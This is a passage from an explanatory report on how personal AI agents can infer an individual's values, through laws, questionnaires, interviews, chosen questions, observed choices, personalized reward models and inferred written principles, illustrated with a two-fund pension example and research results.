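The case rests on legislators' incentive to judge carefully what voters want, since they can lose their seats if they get it wrong. Nay quotes the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who calls legislation "a handy aggregation of the polling data" available to legislators. A ban on using a phone while driving, for example, suggests how citizens weigh convenience against the risk of a crash. Nay considers opinion polls a weaker source because they cover mainstream issues, rarely exist at local level and produce different results when the wording changes.

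Laws can plausibly indicate what a population values. If a country requires pension funds to publish their carbon emissions, an agent could reasonably guess that people there care somewhat about ethical investment, and give it a starting weight of 0.4 instead of zero for a new customer. Laws are an imperfect guide, however, because special interests influence legislation and, as Nay accepts, law also reflects who has held power.

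But suppose there were no noise, and an agent could infer the average citizen's weights exactly from the statutes. If savers 1 and 2 are typical, it would infer weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and choose B, and saver 1 would lose the same 0.6 points as before. A cleverer reading of the law wouldn't help, because both savers live under the same statutes, so any inference from the statutes alone gives the same answer for both. The law can supply a starting estimate, but the agent needs evidence about the individual to move away from it.

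Nay concedes much of this, including that law does not address many values that people hold and that public law guides AI "more through negative than positive directives". Nay turns to contracts and fiduciary duties for the relationship between an agent and one person. One fiduciary rule gives the client any gains that arise from the relationship, unless the two agree otherwise. If fund A paid advisers a commission, it would go to the saver unless the adviser disclosed it and the saver agreed to let the adviser keep it. This removes a bad reason for recommending A, but a perfectly loyal adviser would still have to find out whether the saver wanted A or B.

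### How far people differ

This would matter little if people's weights were nearly the same. Most of the evidence on whether they are comes from chatbot studies in which people choose among answers that are all lawful.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), an early large study, recorded 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, and the participants rated the replies. No single model suited most people. In the American sample, even the best model would be a person's first choice at most 45% of the time when shown beside three others picked at random. Preferences still differed when people asked the same question, as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

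Participants also disagreed about how important it was for an AI to reflect their values. On a scale of 0 to 100, their ratings averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Ratings for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with much less spread.

Those models are long out of date, and people may prefer a reply because it is longer or better laid out, so the 45% figure probably overstates how much values differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 Meta study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, used replies that researchers had selected to differ in values. It showed them to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. Most sets of replies contrasted traditional with secular values, or economic and physical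 security with self-expression, and each set included a balanced reply.

In all five countries the typical person was near the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four corners. This finding is the most directly relevant to personal agents, because these people disagreed with compatriots who live under largely the same laws. An agent could not infer which corner a principal falls into from knowing, for example, that the principal is Brazilian.

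Zhang and colleagues then put the same prompts to 21 language models. Almost all the scores for answers in English fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's own scores. (GPT-4o classified the answers, and was right on 80 to 91% of a set with known labels.) A model's habits are therefore a worse default than the one in the pension example, which was at the average. A default with a weight of 0.9 on return would pick A and leave saver 2 worse off by 2.2 points.

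The models could produce the other answers. When the researchers sampled four replies to a prompt in the ordinary way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked for four replies representing "diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

Researchers disagree about how uniform models are in general. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river. Across 100 open-ended requests, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

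Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this is the wrong comparison. Two answers to one question share a topic and a format, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. In the paper's tests, 20 to 32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains, but nobody has measured how alike human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting alone makes answers more varied. This is encouraging for a personal agent, but somebody has to know which unusual answer the person would want.

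Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers. The raters often disagreed, and reward models (programs that grade answers during training) matched the average human rating less well on the answers that raters disagreed about most. Part of that drop may be statistical, because average ratings tend to be close together when raters are split. Even so, the drop suggests that automated graders are a poor guide on questions whose answers depend on personal values.

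*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, provides the best evidence that individual differences matter less than all this implies. In September 2025, 530 of the original participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. One had been tuned to the participant's own earlier ratings, and another to everyone's pooled ratings. Participants preferred the individually tuned model's first reply 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%, where chance would give 25%. After full conversations, individual tuning added 1.46 points out of 100.

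So in casual conversation, a default drawn from a diverse group of people leaves little average regret. That may not hold for pensions, because a chatbot asked about ethical investing can describe both sides, while an agent with money to invest has to buy something. The tuning also used a small model and only about 45 ratings per person, and a better method might gain more. The differences between people seem to last, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

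The average loss can also be small when a few people lose a lot. If half of all savers were like saver 1 and half like saver 2, they would lose an average of 0.3 points in the default fund, but a saver who cared only about return would lose 2 points.

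## Asking the person: questionnaires, interviews and chosen questions

The obvious way for an agent to find out whether it is working for saver 1 or saver 2 is to ask, which researchers call *elicitation*. The agent can give its principal a standard questionnaire, hold an interview, or choose each question according to what it still needs to know.

| Method | What it captures | What it costs the person | Typical error |
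|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How much broad values matter relative to one another | A few dozen quick ratings | The scores are accurate but don't settle the choice |
| Interview | Reasons, exceptions and limits, in the person's own words | Ten minutes to two hours of talking | The agent gets a vivid portrait that doesn't predict decisions |
| Chosen questions | Whatever would change what the agent does next | Often a few minutes or less | The agent misjudges what it doesn't know, and asks the wrong thing or asks too much |

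### Schwartz's 19 values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a theory of basic human values, which Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, use to study how well chatbots understand people. It had 10 values in 1992 and 19 by 2012. Researchers have validated it in more than 80 countries, according to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, though results from China have been inconsistent. The values fall into four groups, which *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* lists in full:

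| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, concern for others, nature, tolerance |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources, face |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, obeying rules, not upsetting people, tradition, humility |

Schwartz arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive and distant ones conflict, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh explain in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026). An agent that knows someone strongly values stimulation can therefore tentatively guess that they care less than most people about tradition.

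The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the values indirectly. It has 57 short statements, three for each value, about a fictional person of the respondent's gender. One of them, quoted in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, is "It is important to her to care for nature". The respondent rates how similar they are to this person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

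To score a value, the agent averages the three ratings and subtracts the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire. If saver 2 averages 5.3 on nature and 4.3 overall, the centred score is +1.0. Saver 2's neighbour also averages 5.3 on nature, but gives fives and sixes to almost everything and averages 5.3 overall, so the neighbour's centred score is 0. Only saver 2 puts nature above most other things. *Rethinking vegetarianism* gives the usual reason for centring, which is that it removes people's general habits in using the scale. Centring also removes any real difference between someone who cares a lot about everything and someone who cares little about anything. This matters little to an agent with one principal, which only has to weigh that person's values against each other.

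With three items per value, some scores are less reliable than others. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports reliabilities from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for nature, where 1 means the answers for one value agree perfectly.

But even a perfectly accurate score wouldn't settle the pension choice. The agent needs to know whether saver 2's weight on return is above or below 5/7, and no formula converts a score of +1.0 on nature into a weight. It isn't even clear which values imply a preference for return. Someone with a low score for resources, which concerns wealth as a form of power, might still want fund A to provide for a disabled daughter.

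Poole and Jahanbakhsh address part of this problem. They use a language model to rate how relevant each value is to a request, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and multiply that rating by the person's centred score. For a pension, nature might get 1 and humility 0, so a strong score for humility would have no influence. The agent then knows which values to consider, but not how much return saver 2 would give up for them.

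### Interviews about reasons and limits

An interviewer can ask about that directly. Suppose saver 2 tells the agent they want an "ethical" pension. The agent asks why, and saver 2 says an uncle lost a leg to a landmine. The agent asks whether any defence company would be acceptable, and saver 2 says one that makes radar for civilian airports would be. Asked how much return they would give up, saver 2 says "some, but not if I'd have to work past 67". The reason, the exception and the limit all affect which fund is suitable, and none of them could appear in the 57 ratings.

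People sometimes give vague answers, and the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, has built a chatbot to get past them. Its method uses a narrow definition of a value, from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). A value is a set of things a person attends to when choosing, where attending to them is part of living well and not just a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend might check whether it is open and whether it is intimate enough to talk, but only the intimacy reflects a value.

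The chatbot therefore asks what people pay attention to when they choose. If someone replies with a rule or slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask about similar choices, or about a time when the person lived by the value. If they can't think of one, it can ask about somebody they admire and what that person would notice. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of what the person attends to, which the person can edit. Two people who both say "honesty" may end up with different cards, one about admitting the limits of the evidence and the other about speaking from the heart even when it's risky.

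Klingefjord and colleagues tried this on a sample of 500 Americans representative by age, sex and politics. The process took a median of 15 minutes. With the chatbot, 97% of participants produced a card, including people who had opened with slogans such as "Abortion is murder", and 89.1% felt well represented.

These results are encouraging for a short conversation, but participants were describing how a chatbot should answer somebody else, such as a parent whose son won't do his homework. A person might want the chatbot to be patient with that boy and still be strict at home. Feeling well represented is also weaker evidence than an agent correctly predicting your choices.

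### Whether interviews predict choices

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first posted in 2024 and since revised, Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a model, which predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

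| What the model knew | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| *The participants themselves, two weeks later* | *79.5%* |

Picking the commonest answer every time would have scored 59.3%, so the interviews helped a good deal. Fixed survey questions helped just as much.

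*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) found that interviewing people barely improved a model's predictions of their answers to moral dilemmas. After a one-hour typed interview with a model, 46 adults answered 25 dilemmas in which values or obligations conflicted. A second model then predicted their answers. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the majority's answer for everyone was right 40.7% of the time.

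Su and colleagues then had another model look for what had gone wrong. In 85% of the errors it examined, nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. When a model that hadn't seen the answers judged which option the transcript favoured, it matched the person's choice 35% of the time. The majority's answer matched that choice in 48% of the same cases. The follow-up questions did make it much easier to guess someone's Myers-Briggs personality type, so the interviews described what people were like, but they didn't show how those people would resolve a particular conflict.

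The sample was small, but the results make a gain of more than about three percentage points unlikely. The findings probably differ because the studies tested different predictions. Park and colleagues' gains were in predicting attitudes and personality. Neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions of how their participants played economic games for real money. A personal agent's decisions often resemble the games and dilemmas more than the survey. Saver 2 could talk for two hours about a love of forests without helping the agent decide about fund A.

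Follow-up questions don't seem to solve this either. In Su and colleagues' comparison, questions adapted to each person gave 40.2% accuracy and four fixed ones gave 39.4%, a difference well within chance. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from interviews with homeowners about windows and doors. The AI interviewer drew out longer and deeper answers than fixed questions did, and it matched professional interviewers for depth at a platform fee of $20 per half-hour session, against roughly $150 for a professional's time. But its transcripts were no better for predicting how the same people would react to advertisements and sales claims.

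Adding the person's response to one similar task did improve Deng and colleagues' predictions of ratings. Su and colleagues recommend asking about past choices that had the same structure as the decision ahead. For the pension, the agent could ask about the last time saver 2 paid more for something because of how a company behaved, and what price would have been too high. This suggestion is sensible but not yet proven. Su and colleagues' own fixed questions partly followed this approach, for instance by asking about a forced compromise, but accuracy didn't improve.

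A long interview isn't necessarily a good one, but a very short one may miss basic facts. The intake interviews for Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents traded employees' belongings, took under 10 minutes and didn't always yield much detail.

### Choosing the next question

An agent with one decision to make can skip most of the person's life story and ask about what it still needs to know to decide. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this method in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, and called it generative active task elicitation. The model writes its own questions ("generative"), and each question can depend on the earlier answers ("active").

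The study gave each of 388 people five minutes to convey their preferences about one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions, which were either open-ended, yes-or-no, or invented cases to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or, for the articles, labelled examples. GPT-4 then estimated the probability that each person would say yes to each of a set of new cases.

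The model's questions did better than the participants' own paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the bread result could be due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

GPT-4 chose its questions by following a plain instruction to be informative. Later systems choose more systematically. *TO-GATE* (2025) penalizes a model for ineffective questions during training. The questioner in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) learns to start with broad questions and move to details. *BED-LLM* (2025) picks the question expected to yield the most information. It recommended films to 200 simulated users better than a model that was simply told to ask questions.

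However, an agent needs answers that could change its choice, not just answers that are informative. Learning whether saver 2 dislikes tobacco more than gambling might reveal a lot about them, but the answer can't change the choice if fund B holds neither. Asking how they feel about fund C is also pointless, because the agent isn't allowed to buy it.

### What a question is worth

A better measure is how much the answer is likely to improve the decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea from decision theory to language-model agents. Let *b* be the agent's beliefs about what the person wants, and *V*(*b*) the expected total of the best option under those beliefs. If a question *q* could receive the answers *y*, each with probability *p*(*y*), and *b<sub>y</sub>* is what the agent would believe after hearing *y*, then

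value of *q* = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b<sub>y</sub>*) − *V*(*b*)

The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost of asking, and stops when no question is worth its cost.

Suppose the agent thinks its principal is equally likely to be saver 1 or saver 2, and can ask a question that separates them.

| Strategy | Total for saver 1 | Total for saver 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
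| Choose A without asking | 6.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Choose B without asking | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Ask, get a true answer, then choose | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is B, worth 6.4 points. A true answer raises this to 6.7, so the question is worth asking if the burden on the saver is less than 0.3 points. A minute's thought is surely a smaller burden than that when choosing a pension that will last for decades, though perhaps not when choosing a sandwich filling.

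A question's value also depends on what the agent already believes. If the agent is 90% sure that it serves saver 2, the question is worth only 0.06, because it can probably predict the answer. The wording also has to distinguish between the savers. "Do you care about ethics?" is worth nothing here, because saver 1 gives ethics a weight of 0.2 and could truthfully say yes. The agent can instead ask about the trade-off directly: "Would you accept 6 out of 10 for return instead of 8, to raise the fund's ethics score from 2 to 7?"

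Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and shopping. A language model estimated both the beliefs and the likely answers. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. With a fixed number of questions, asking more helped up to a point, after which the burden of each further question outweighed its benefit.

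One exception was a game that combined animals and illnesses. The method beat its best rival by 1.36 points when the penalty for each question was 0.05, but when the penalty was 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs should do no worse on average by following the rule than by asking nothing, so the model had probably overestimated how much the answers would help. A personal agent with the same fault would ask its principal too many questions because it would calculate that each one was worth the interruption.

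Two newer designs are meant to get more from each answer. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), the model has a limited number of messages, can stop early when it judges that it has enough information, and then writes general rules that it can apply to later decisions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot asks people to compare two behaviours. It targets its questions at the features that are still uncertain and tells the person which features to look at. When there were few questions, targeting them made learning up to 30.8% better than a standard method.

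That result comes from simulated users, as do those of *TO-GATE* and *BED-LLM*. Li and colleagues found that simulated people could replace real ones for questions about articles or email addresses, but not for questions about the morality of stealing bread. Results from simulated users are therefore least reliable on moral questions, where a person's values matter most.

### When the answer is wrong

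The question is worth 0.3 only if the saver always answers correctly. If savers of both types describe themselves correctly only 90% of the time, it is worth 0.16, about half as much. If they are right less than about 79% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the agent would do better to choose B whatever they say. Answers go wrong for several reasons, some easier to deal with than others.

Of these problems, fatigue has the best remedy, which is to ask less. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An actual 24-minute interview might do worse, since people may take a while to open up. An agent can also spread its questions over weeks and ask each one when a decision depends on it.

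Framing is harder, because Saver 2 may say no to "giving up return for ethics" and yes to "refusing to profit from landmines", although both describe fund B. Answers can also depend on what happened just before the question. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that a brief conversation with a chatbot temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a personal focus. The agent can frame the same trade-off in opposite ways on different days, and rely more on the answers if they agree. If they disagree, it knows that the person's answer is unstable, but not which version to believe.

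Some people make up an answer on the spot because they have never considered the matter. The agent should let them say "I don't know", and repeat important questions later. In Park and colleagues' study, about a fifth of people's survey answers had changed after two weeks. Repeating a question will catch many invented answers, but not those the person remembers and gives again. Asking about a real occasion makes it harder to invent an answer, though people tidy up their reasons in hindsight.

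People also give answers because they sound good. Saver 1 might claim to care more about ethics than they do. Centring the questionnaire scores corrects for someone who agrees with everything, but not for someone who exaggerates only the admirable values. The Meaning Alignment Institute writes that its chatbot double-checks that it is neither planting values in people's minds nor recording ones that merely sound good, but gives no figures for how often this works. Yun and colleagues cite research suggesting that people feel less pressure to look good in front of a chatbot, but that may not hold for an agent that remembers everything and also writes to their friends. Attaching a price to the question, as with the two funds, probably helps more, because the flattering answer then means giving up returns. Those returns are imaginary, though, so saver 1 can still claim to give up more than they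 really would.

Finally, people's choices can contradict what they have said. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". This person had probably forgotten about university addresses. An agent can catch such oversights by testing a stated rule on concrete cases before relying on it. If saver 2 rules out arms manufacturers, the agent can ask about a company that makes both airliners and missiles.

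Other contradictions are harder to explain. If saver 2 bought shares in a missile company last spring, they may have changed their mind since, or not looked closely, or care less about landmines than they believe. The agent can show them the purchase and ask which of these it was, but only if it has been tracking what they do.

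## Inferring values from what the person says and does

When saver 2 buys shares in a missile company, the agent learns something about that person's values without asking a question. This takes none of the person's time and can pick up tastes they have never put into words. But the agent sees only a purchase, a message or a ranking, and has to infer which values could have produced it.

### A model of how people choose

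To work backwards, the agent needs some idea of how values lead to choices. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, though not every time:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(*b* × *V*(*a*)), for each *a* in the permitted set

Here *a* is an option, P(*a*) is the probability that the person picks it, and *V*(*a*) is how good it is by the person's own values, such as a fund's total for one of the savers. The exponential function, exp, makes every value positive and gives better options a larger share. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent gets the probabilities by dividing each option's figure by the sum for the whole permitted set. *b* measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. If *b* is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very large they almost always choose the best option.

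With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which developers commonly assume when training language models on human preferences (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*).

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be serving saver 1 or saver 2, sets *b* at 1, and sees its principal choose fund A over fund B. Saver 1, whose totals are 6.8 and 6.2, would choose A about 65% of the time. Saver 2, whose totals are 4.4 and 6.6, would choose it about 10% of the time. The probability that the principal is saver 1 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.10), or about 0.87. If the principal had chosen B, the probability of saver 2 would have risen only to 0.72, because saver 1 finds the two funds almost equally good and would often pick B too.

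The agent also has to use the right permitted set. Fund C has the highest return, but it is unlicensed, so the saver never had the chance to buy it. If the agent includes C in the set by mistake, it treats the purchase of A as a refusal of C. Someone who cared mainly about return would probably have bought C, so the agent gives saver 1 a probability of only 0.69.

### Why the same conduct fits several explanations

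People act on what they believe as well as on what they value. Suppose saver 2 has read a misleading brochure and thinks fund A deserves 7 for ethics when it deserves 2. By saver 2's own weights, A seems worth 7.4 and B 6.6, so saver 2 buys A, just as saver 1 would. Watching its principal buy more of A won't help the agent work out whether they have saver 1's weights or saver 2's weights and a false belief, because both would lead to the same purchases. The agent would do better to tell its principal what the fund holds and see whether they sell.

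The formula has a similar ambiguity. The probabilities depend only on *b* multiplied by the difference in value, so a careful person with a mild preference behaves like a careless person with a strong one. A difference of 2.2 points with *b* at 1 gives the same probabilities as a difference of 1.1 with *b* at 2. People presumably also take more care when choosing a pension than a sandwich, so an agent that uses the same *b* for both will treat sandwich choices as stronger evidence of the person's values than they are.

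Some people regularly fail to do what they think best. If a man buys cigarettes every morning but has tried to quit four times, his receipts alone suggest that he values smoking, even though he wishes he didn't smoke. The agent also has to consider what he says, such as a message telling his sister that he'll try to quit again on Monday. Even then, it may not know whether his purchases or his words better reflect his values.

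### When a rule explains the conduct

Rules can also mislead the agent, because they make people with different values behave alike. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that its principal cares about recycling, and then sees them recycle. How far the estimate should move depends on whether they had to:

| | Carers who recycle | Others who recycle | Estimate if the person recycles | Estimate if they don't |
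|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Enforced | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Where recycling is voluntary, people who care are three times as likely to recycle as people who don't, so the estimate rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. Where the city enforces recycling, nearly everyone does it, so seeing a person recycle raises the estimate only to 0.51. Under enforcement, the agent learns more from a person who breaks the rule than from one who keeps it.

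The error grows quickly if the agent uses the wrong row. Suppose it watches ten weeks of enforced recycling, treats each week as separate evidence and assumes that the recycling was voluntary. It will become more than 99.99% sure that the person cares. With the right figures it would be 58% sure, and even that is probably too high, because sorting rubbish soon becomes a habit rather than a new decision each week.

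The agent should therefore record which rules applied when it observed the conduct. "Marta sorted her glass every week from January to June, in a building that fines tenants who don't" is a better entry than "Marta recycles" because the agent can reinterpret it later. If Marta moves somewhere without fines, her first few weeks there are worth watching closely, because the move is a real border test and the agent can observe what she does instead of imagining it.

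Laws are only one source of this problem. An employer's travel policy can make someone who prefers comfort fly economy for years. A pre-ticked box at checkout can fill someone's order history with insurance they never noticed. A rule may influence behavior even without a penalty, since most people in the traffic-light experiment waited for green although nobody would have punished them for crossing.

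The agent can also misread a person's choice when the agent itself picked the options. If it shows Marta only apartments near her office, she will rent one there, even if she would rather live near her mother. The agent can learn from her choice only by comparing it with the other apartments she saw, so it should keep a record of those too.

### Learning from comparisons

Chatbots can collect a tidier kind of evidence by showing someone two replies and asking which is better. Each answer is one observation for the Bradley-Terry model. Training a separate reward model to score replies for each person would take far more comparisons than anybody would sit through. Researchers get round this by learning a set of components from many people, then learning only how much each component matters to the individual. Barreto and colleagues write person *h*'s score for reply *y* to request *x* as

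*r<sub>h</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = *w<sub>h</sub>* · *φ*(*x*, *y*)

The components *φ* are the same for everybody, and *w<sub>h</sub>* holds the person's weights. The model multiplies each component by its weight and adds the results to get the score. The pension formula works the same way, with return and ethics as its two components, but a reward model learns its components from the rankings, and nobody needs to name them. *LoRe* (2025) describes a similar design, which keeps the components fixed for a new user and looks for the weights that best fit the user's few comparisons.

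A single reward model fails people whose tastes differ from the majority's. Personal weights are meant to avoid this. Barreto and colleagues tested this approach on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After 10 rankings from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other preferences correctly.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a new user's weights as a range of possibilities, whereas *LoRe* gives a single best guess. The range can show when an agent should ask the user before acting. For example, if a saver's weight on return could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent should ask before choosing a fund.

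Real people have proved much harder to model than simulated ones. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (November 2026) split each person's weights into the population average and a personal deviation from it. They could then set all the deviations to zero and see how much accuracy the model lost.

On the data from Meta's five-country study, its accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shared weights raised accuracy from about 64% to 67%, but the personal weights did not reliably improve it there or on the PRISM data. People who had made more than 200 comparisons were no easier to personalise for. For new users with only five comparisons, the personal weights made predictions slightly worse because the model was fitting noise.

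The method can find individual tastes when they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues invented users with opposing tastes. A single set of weights predicted these users' choices 52% of the time, compared with 91% when each user had their own weights. They also planted two opposing tastes in the PRISM data, where using individual weights raised accuracy from 54% to about 83%.

Eldagla and colleagues accept that real preferences may be weaker than the planted ones, or may take a form that the method can't detect. The second possibility seems quite likely. Meta's study found that people in the same country wanted different answers, but Eldagla and colleagues described every reply using the internal states of one existing reward model, and a model built to score replies for everybody may discard much of what people disagree about.

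Earlier results looked far better, partly because of a bug. *LoRe*'s published code turned each rejected reply into a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, but left the preferred reply as ordinary text, so a model could identify the preferred reply by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

A model that predicts well may not reveal what a person values, because different components with different weights can make identical predictions. For example, saver 1's formula is 0.8 × return + 0.2 × ethics, but 0.5 × (return + ethics) + 0.3 × (return − ethics) gives every fund the same total. Neither 0.5 nor 0.3 measures how much saver 1 cares about anything in particular. An agent may use such weights to make predictions, but it shouldn't record them in the value profile as values.

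The agent also cannot simply give the profile to an existing reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that adding raw user profiles made standard reward models less accurate at judging replies, because they had not been trained to use such information. Training a new model to do this is also hard. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), models trained to rate personalised replies reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the problem may be that people are poor judges of what suits a stranger.

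### Turning choices into written principles

A principal can check inferred values when they are written as sentences rather than as a list of unnamed weights. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles and a model uses them to judge replies. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, instead start with the judgements and look for principles that would reproduce them.

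For each pair of replies, a language model suggests principles that might explain why the person chose one over the other, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program keeps those that match the person's choices most often. The result is a short constitution that the person can read and edit.

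Findeis and colleagues tried this on two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different models. The program derived a constitution of three principles for each user, from 9 choices by one and 12 by the other. Each constitution helped a model reproduce its own user's choices but worked poorly for the other's. However, the constitutions were tested on the same choices they were derived from, and with so few choices and so many candidate principles, some principles would fit by luck.

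Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested the method on large sets of comparisons from many people. The constitutions correctly predicted about 65% of the choices the method had not been given, compared with 50% for guessing. But much depended on how the principles were applied. A model that weighed a constitution as a whole agreed only 73% of the time with a simple program that counted how many principles favoured each reply. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78%.

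In the pension fund example, the principles don't specify how much each one matters to the saver. "Prefer higher returns" and "prefer ethical companies" are true of both savers, so they could have identical constitutions and still want different funds. If the agent counts principles, funds A and B tie at one each. If it leaves the decision to a language model, the model has to supply its own weight, which the saver can't see in the constitution.

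Different models also interpret the same words differently. Clifford and colleagues found that two models chose the same reply as the one a principle favoured about 73% of the time, whereas one model asked twice made the same choice 81% of the time. So upgrading the model behind a personal agent could change how the agent treats its principal even if the constitution stays the same. The agent could keep some of the original choices and check that the new model still reproduces them to detect such a change.

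A constitution that fits a person's choices may still give the wrong reasons for them. Several constitutions can explain the same choices, and Findeis and colleagues warn that none of them proves what the person was thinking. Some of their constitutions included a preference for long-winded replies, which few people would say they wanted. Perhaps the longer replies were also more thorough. The agent should present each principle as a guess, along with the choices behind it, so that the person can correct it, for example by explaining that they picked a reply because it answered their question.

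### Reading values from a month of chat

People reveal a lot about themselves by talking about their day, even without comparing options. Yun and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from such talk, using a method they call the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT).

Twenty people in their twenties, from 15 cultural backgrounds, chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to behave like a curious human friend, and its instructions didn't mention values. Each person had to hold at least eight conversations of five minutes or more, and they sent an average of 159 messages. They also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. In a two-hour interview, they then examined three things that AI models had made from their chats.

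The first was a map of the topics participants had discussed with the chatbot. They found it thorough, sometimes uncomfortably so, but several noticed that it left out anything they hadn't discussed. One pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the chatbot's picture of her would be based entirely on her job.

Next, participants rated a model's answers to five questions, including what the wealthy owe to society and some personal questions they had written themselves. The model had answered each question in four ways: from the chats, from the person's questionnaire scores, from random scores, and as the person's opposite. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing which was which. On the personal questions, the answers based on chats averaged 4.8 and those based on the questionnaire 4.6, compared with 3.7 for random scores and 2.3 for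 the opposite. The questionnaire, which takes minutes, did nearly as well as a month of conversation, even though the ratings probably favour the chats because they mix what people would say with how they would say it.

Finally, a model read each person's chats and filled in the questionnaire on their behalf, so the researchers could compare its predictions with the person's own answers.

| Value | Same answer | Within one point |
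|---|---|---|
| Caring | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% |
| Nature | 36.5% | 69.8% |
| Resources | 22.2% | 49.2% |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% |
| Obeying rules | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| *Average of all 19* | *30.1%* | *63.6%* |

A random guess on the six-point scale would match the person's answer 17% of the time and fall within one point of it no more than half the time. The model did better than that on average, and overall its scores correlated moderately with people's own, at about 0.58. A harder test would compare the model with simply predicting the average person's answers for every participant.

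The model did worst at matching people's answers about obeying rules, where it was no better than the die. This may be because a casual chat, like Marta's recycling, seldom shows whether someone obeys a rule out of respect for it or to avoid a fine.

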